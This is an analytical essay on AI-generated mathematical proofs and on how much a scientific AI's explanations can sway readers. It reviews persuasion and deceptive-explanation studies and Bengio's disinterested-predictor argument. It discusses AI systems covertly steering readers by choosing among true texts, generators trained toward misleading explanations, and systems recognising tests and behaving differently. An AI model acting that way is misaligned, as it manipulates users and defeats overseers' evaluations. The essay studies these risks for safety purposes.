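AI gave mathematicians a much wider range of outputs in 2026, often with no more explanation. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map uses polynomials to send each point in space to another point, and can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed everywhere. On 20 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. The map can be reversed near every point, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −0.25), (1,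 −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5) to the same point, (−0.25, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed everywhere.

Anyone with the formula for the map can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the whole counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The check showed that the formula worked but not why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that 1,299 coefficients have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Presented this way, the formula looks like "a massive miracle".

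Tao's post, dated the day after the announcement, explains most of what was puzzling about the counterexample. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one, so pairs that are far apart can have the same product. But if someone knows roughly which root belongs to the linear factor, a slightly altered cubic still determines the pair, provided that the two factors share no root and an extra condition fixes their scale. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs.

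The pairs still form a space with too many dimensions. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it and shows by calculation that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Other types of slice don't have this property, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why this one does.

This was very fast, but Tao had the complete formula and an existing geometric explanation. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and got less far. They used simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula, but not its coefficients.

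Suppose a predictor had instead given the conjecture a probability of 0.00 in three dimensions. Mathematicians would have known to stop trying to prove it and start looking for a counterexample, which would have been useful after decades without a solution. But the probability contains no information about multiplying polynomials. The formula has about 60 symbols, or roughly 300 bits, so a user could have extracted it with about 300 yes-or-no queries, provided the predictor had worked it out.

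### Proofs that people could not read

The exponential time hypothesis is about puzzles with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time any method needs to solve all such puzzles grows exponentially with n. Aaronson reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a method whose time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), more slowly than any true exponential.

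OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before the release. The team still planned a working group to produce a version that people could read in full, with a review meeting by the end of the year and another in 2027.

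The team could rewrite this proof because they had a complete, machine-checked argument to work from. It also helped that two of them had proposed the hypothesis. With only a predictor's probability of 0.01 for the hypothesis, they would have had to find the method themselves.

Other proofs have also been hard to follow. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September, mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. But experts had already understood an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

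The most extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Alpöge and Claude produced in November. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge tried to get a readable version from Claude and received more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so he published a four-page note instead. Lean experts certified the proof within a day, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

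A longer output doesn't necessarily explain more. If a line of Lean averages 40 characters, the Riemann proof contains about 5 billion bits, but people have so far learned less from it than from the 300-bit Jacobian formula. Experts could keep that formula in mind and look for a familiar structure in it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. That definition seems too strict, because the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and they can now drop that condition without reading the code. For this purpose, a bare verdict is enough if it is certain. A predictor's 0.999 would be strong encouragement, but it would not justify dropping the condition.

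Mathematicians can't use a proof's ideas elsewhere if they don't understand them. In early October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate, but only ten came with a summary of the model's attempts. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them. He adds that people could leave this work to AI if they were happy to give up understanding it themselves.

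People who can explain results are now in short supply. Aaronson said the October refutation arrived while researchers were still struggling to digest earlier results. According to McBurnett, Tao has called on mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it. A scientific predictor could cause a similar backlog, because it could settle questions much faster than specialists could work out why the answers were right.

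### Measuring an explanation by its reader's predictions

None of these cases shows how much more people would have learned from a different kind of output. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this. The benchmark has ten simulated environments, which model things such as the growth of dugongs or the numbers of predators and prey. An AI "scientist" runs ten experiments in an environment and writes a length-limited explanation of what it found. A second AI, the novice, reads the explanation and predicts new results without doing any experiments. The explanation is judged by how accurate those predictions are.

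The novice was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the models acting as scientists are also old now. Larger models generally wrote more helpful explanations. But novices made worse predictions than the scientists who had done the experiments, so the explanations did not convey everything the scientists had learned. The explanations helped novices predict the growth of dugongs, but did little to help them predict moral judgements about whom a self-driving car should save.

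The moral judgements environment may not be a fair test. *Model Discovery Agent* leaves out this environment and one about emotions because a language model plays the human participants in both. An AI scientist in these environments is studying the language model's preferences, which may have no compact mechanism to explain.

The same method could compare interfaces. Researchers could train one predictor on a simulated disease and divide newcomers into groups. One group would spend an hour putting queries to the predictor, another would study a formal theory and a third would read a generator's explanation with the predictor's scores. Everyone would then lose access to the system and predict how new patients would respond to treatment. The score could be the share of the predictor's advantage that a person has acquired:

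share learned = (E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − E_p)

Here E₀ is the average error of newcomers who had no help, E₁ is the error of those who used the interface, and E_p is the predictor's own error. Suppose newcomers without help are wrong by 30 points on an inflammation scale, and the predictor by 10. If an hour of queries reduces the newcomers' error to 24, they have learned enough to close 30% of the gap between their error and the predictor's. If a formal theory reduces it to 16, they have learned enough to close 70%.

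Some of the test patients would have to be unlike any the newcomers had studied. Otherwise a good rule of thumb would score as well as the right theory, as the orbit network showed. The readers should also be people, because an AI novice might make good use of a thousand lines of code that no doctor could follow. The score would not measure whether an explanation had also persuaded its readers of something false.

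People who predict well may also not know what to investigate next. BoxingGym scores this separately by comparing the information expected from a chosen experiment with that expected from the best of 100 random experiments. In some environments, the model Qwen-32B predicted well but chose relatively uninformative experiments. Each group of newcomers could take the same test by proposing an experiment on the disease. People who had only seen probabilities might do worse here than in the prediction test, since the answers don't identify which hidden causes to consider.

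The study should include specialists as well as newcomers. In Go, the less skilled professionals gained more from AI than the best ones did, but even they had spent years learning what makes a position good or bad. Specialists in the disease could probably also learn a fair amount from bare probabilities, by changing one detail at a time and finding a reason for each change in the answer. They would still be worse off than Go players, who can list every legal move. A newcomer would also lack the specialists' vocabulary, and might leave after an hour with only a few memorised answers.

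## How much influence an explanation can carry

A written explanation would probably teach those newcomers more than an hour of bare probabilities. It would also give the AI more ways to influence them, and the reason for allowing only numbers was to limit that influence. How serious the risk is depends on how much influence an explanation can carry and how explanations affect their readers.

### Width and free choice

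The width of a text depends on how many other texts could have appeared in its place. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated this for English by asking people to guess a passage one letter at a time. They often guessed correctly because earlier words make later ones easier to predict, and Shannon concluded that each letter carries only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits. An explanation of 300 words has about 1,800 characters, counting spaces, so its width is between about 1,100 and 2,300 bits. For comparison, 2,000 bits is close enough.

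| Output | Possible outputs | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One probability in whole percents | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Causal graph of five quantities | 29,281 | 14.8 bits |
| Causal graph of ten quantities | about 4.2 quintillion | 61.9 bits |
| Explanation of 300 words | about 2^2,000 | about 2,000 bits |

A 300-word explanation can therefore carry about as much information as 300 probabilities. But most of the 2^2,000 possible texts would be false or irrelevant answers to any particular question. Suppose a doctor asks why a drug works, and 1,024 of the possible texts are true and equally good explanations. Requiring the AI to give one of these fixes 1,990 of the 2,000 bits and leaves it 10 bits of free choice. Real explanations probably leave more. If each of 20 sentences had two equally accurate wordings, the wording alone would give the AI 20 bits.

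A wide output can be safer than a narrow one if it has only one correct form. Suppose someone asks an AI for the smaller of the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. The answer can have 300 digits, or about 1,000 bits, as wide as 150 words of English. But arithmetic fixes every digit, and anyone can check the answer by division. Now suppose a doctor asks the AI to recommend one of 16 drugs that work equally well. This answer is only 4 bits wide, but the AI is free to choose all 4, so a hidden preference for one manufacturer could decide which drug the patient gets.

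Limiting an explanation's length is a crude protection. It would be better to directly limit the AI's free choice in how to write it, as normal forms do for some formal theories. Formal rules are not enough by themselves, because a valid proof can contain needless steps that carry other content, as Armstrong pointed out to an entrant in the oracle contest.

### Choosing the most persuasive text

Even ten bits of free choice, enough to pick one of 1,024 explanations, can affect what readers favour. Suppose the 1,024 explanations are all true but differ in how far they move readers towards favouring a certain drug, and these effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The most persuasive explanation would move readers about 3.2 points further than a randomly chosen one would on average.

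The first few bits of choice add the most influence. The most persuasive of 12 explanations, a choice of 3.6 bits, would move readers 1.6 points further than an average one. The most persuasive of a million, a choice of 20 bits, would move them 4.9 points further. Reducing an AI's free choice from 20 bits to 10 would therefore remove only about a third of the 4.9-point advantage.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on real people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 versions of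 each reply, and a second model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

With openly available Llama models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had told the model choosing the replies to favour false claims. For commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points on average. The team suggests that the commercial models' replies may have been more alike, which would have left less to choose from.

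### Claims, length and bare verdicts

The number of factual claims an AI made best predicted how persuasive it was. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points. Giving the model personal information about the reader added only 0.43 points.

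Most of this persuasion happened in conversation, but the team also tested a single 200-word message, which is closer to the explanation a scientific AI might provide. The message shifted opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them 3 or 4 points more. At Shannon's rates, the message was roughly 700 to 1,600 bits wide.

Shortening a text makes it less persuasive, but not in proportion to the words cut. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. One experiment cut the AI's replies from an average of 294 words to 55 and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its persuasive effect, otherwise about 13.9 points, fell by 4.2. Cutting four-fifths of the words therefore removed about 30% of the effect, and the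 delay may have caused some of that loss.

The shorter replies cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with how strongly readers felt that their partner had made things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

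Unlike these two studies, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included a condition in which the AI gave only its verdict. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled each one true or false, and participants could change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

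Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The one-bit verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the damage. Explanations whose reasoning didn't support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines, so some readers were evidently checking the logic. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

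This is a problem for anyone who relies on narrow output to contain a dishonest AI. If people believe an AI knows the facts, they will often accept its verdict even when it gives no reason. A bare verdict would probably have less effect on political opinions, because few people think an AI can look up the right tax policy. The questions scientists would ask a predictor are more like the headlines than like political questions.

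### When the AI is honestly wrong

In all these experiments, somebody had told the AI to persuade or deceive. Even an honest predictor will make mistakes, and an explanation could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Three studies measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without an explanation.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with an AI's answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) showed groups of 25 people problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. All of them saw the AI's certainty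 as a percentage and could open two documents of evidence. In all three studies, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Task | AI's answer | Accepted with no explanation | Accepted with an argument for the answer | Accepted with an explanation that included doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | not tested |
| Factual questions | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | not tested |
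| Exam problems | Right | 60.4% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Exam problems | Wrong | 54.2% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Fact-checking | Right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Fact-checking | Wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

An explanation that argued for a wrong answer raised acceptance of that answer by about four or five percentage points in every study. When the explanation also gave reasons for doubt, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did with no explanation. These differences are small, about four judgements in a hundred in the exam study, and Warren and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of explanations on reliance. But the pattern suggests that an explanation's purpose matters more than its length, since one that covers both sides can be as long as one that argues for the answer.

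Another result from the exam study supports this. Some participants saw the AI's complete working, which it had produced to solve the problem rather than to convince anyone. They accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such working makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures show no increase for wrong answers.

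Even a one-sided explanation might improve decisions on average if the AI is accurate. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did in the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations would raise the share of correct decisions by about 10 points (0.95 × 11.0 − 0.05 × 4.6). This average doesn't account for the severity of mistakes, which matters if the remaining 5% includes the most dangerous ones.

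Explanations can also discourage people from checking. When the AI was wrong, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave no explanation, but only 27.6% of the time if it gave one. That drop would be a serious problem for users of a predictor, who depend on further queries to find its mistakes. In the fact-checking study, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

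Evidence can help people notice mistakes, if they look at it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, links to mostly accurate sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%).

Doctors seem to have treated citations as a reason not to check the AI's advice. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who first answered incorrectly adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Doctors who first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations might not explain the whole gap.

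The best result for explanations comes from a task in which readers could check the reasoning themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw its written explanations answered 72.5% correctly. Those who saw its probability for each option answered 47.0% correctly, and would have done better by copying the AI every time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities.

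Explanations had no such advantage on visual puzzles. In one version of that test, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, going from 49.8% to 48.8%. The main comparisons had only 20 people per group, so the size of the effect on the logic questions is uncertain. Still, words would plausibly help more with an argument than with a pattern of shapes.

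Evidence on the best length for an explanation is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI answers of 42 to 150 words. Their 24 participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. However, each question came with an answer of only one length, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot.

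### Whether width matters without an aim

Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to an AI's aims rather than to how much information its explanations can carry. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They argue that an aim can be recognised by its results, because a system with an aim reliably produces an outcome that a system without one would almost never reach.

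Suppose a harmful plan would succeed only if an AI chose one particular text out of 1,024 equally true ones on ten occasions. An AI that aimed to make the plan succeed could choose the right text every time. One that chose at random would succeed with a probability of 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. On this view, having many texts to choose from is harmless if nothing in the system has an aim. More options make an accidental success less likely, though they would make an AI with an aim more powerful.

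The bound they prove on dangerous predictors follows the same reasoning:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small because the errors would have to be coordinated and training never rewards their effects.

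The argument does not cover harms that need only one unlucky choice. If one in ten true explanations would mislead a doctor about a drug's risks, an AI with no aim would still produce a misleading one fairly often. The bound also applies only to the predictor, which outputs probabilities. The generator writes the explanations, so it would have to be free of aims too for them to be safe in the same way.

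Developers could easily give a generator an aim by training it on readers' ratings. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants called one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and two-sided ones 72.4% of the time, even though the one-sided explanations led them to accept more wrong answers. Training on those ratings would reward the more misleading kind. The selection of persuasive replies in the 2025 experiments shows the same danger. Bengio and colleagues prohibit such feedback when training the predictor, and a developer who wanted safe explanations would need to prohibit it for the generator too.

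Critics reply that an output can steer people even if everyone calls it a prediction. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but if somebody always plays its highest-rated move, the two together are a chess player, even though the program hasn't changed. This objection applies just as much to narrow outputs, since the player needs only one number for each legal move.

Consistent errors could also have much the same effect as a deliberate aim. Suppose an AI slightly overestimates the benefits of one type of drug because of a gap in its data. Every explanation it writes might then favor that type of drug, and thousands of researchers might come to favor it too. Errors with a common cause are coordinated, yet the safety argument treats coordinated errors as very rare. A wide output would make this worse if the error affected which facts the AI mentioned as well as the probabilities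 it gave.

An honest explanation can also be dangerous because of what people do with it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer. A truthful answer might include building an AI agent to work on the problem, even if the system has no goal of getting one built. Bengio and colleagues largely accept the point and exclude deliberate misuse by people from their safety guarantee.

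### Changing the stakes but not the question

The two sides disagree about what would happen if an AI had something to gain from its readers' decisions. If the AI has an aim, its explanation of a disease should depend on what readers will do with it, whereas a disinterested AI's explanation should not. An experiment could test this by changing the stakes while keeping the question the same.

Researchers could simulate a disease that two drugs, A and B, treat equally well. They would train one system only to explain the data, and a second to do the same with an added reward whenever readers chose drug A. Both systems would then describe the disease as probabilities, as a causal graph and in 300 words of text. In half the runs, the researchers would tell the systems that the hospital will keep using the AI if most readers choose A, and in the other half, if most choose B. Readers would see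 only the description and then choose a drug.

If Bengio and colleagues are right, readers of the first system's descriptions should choose A equally often in both halves, however wide the output is. If the choices follow the stakes, the system is steering, and a larger difference for text than for probabilities would show that a wider output helps it steer. The second system tests whether the experiment can detect steering. Its readers should choose A more often than the first system's readers, probably by the largest margin when they read text.

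A third possibility is that most readers of the first system's explanations choose A whatever the stakes. The system would then have a consistent bias without an aim, as some critics expect. To test whether the bias came from the system's choice among true texts, researchers could have a program pick at random from a large set of equally accurate explanations and see whether readers still preferred A.

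The experiment would need about 4,400 readers in each half, for each type of output, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53% in the share who choose A. That is still far fewer than took part in the 2025 persuasion experiments. The harder problem is that a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it. Finding no steering in a small system would also be weak evidence about a much more capable one.

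Misuse needs a different test, because an AI with no free choice in what it writes could still give the correct recipe for a poison. Researchers could give beginners a harmless chemical task that requires similar skills, and compare how many succeed with probabilities, a formal theory or a written explanation. The written explanation would probably help most, for the same reason that it would help a doctor understand a disease. If so, developers would have to limit who can ask about dangerous subjects, because more honest explanations would only make the recipe more reliable.
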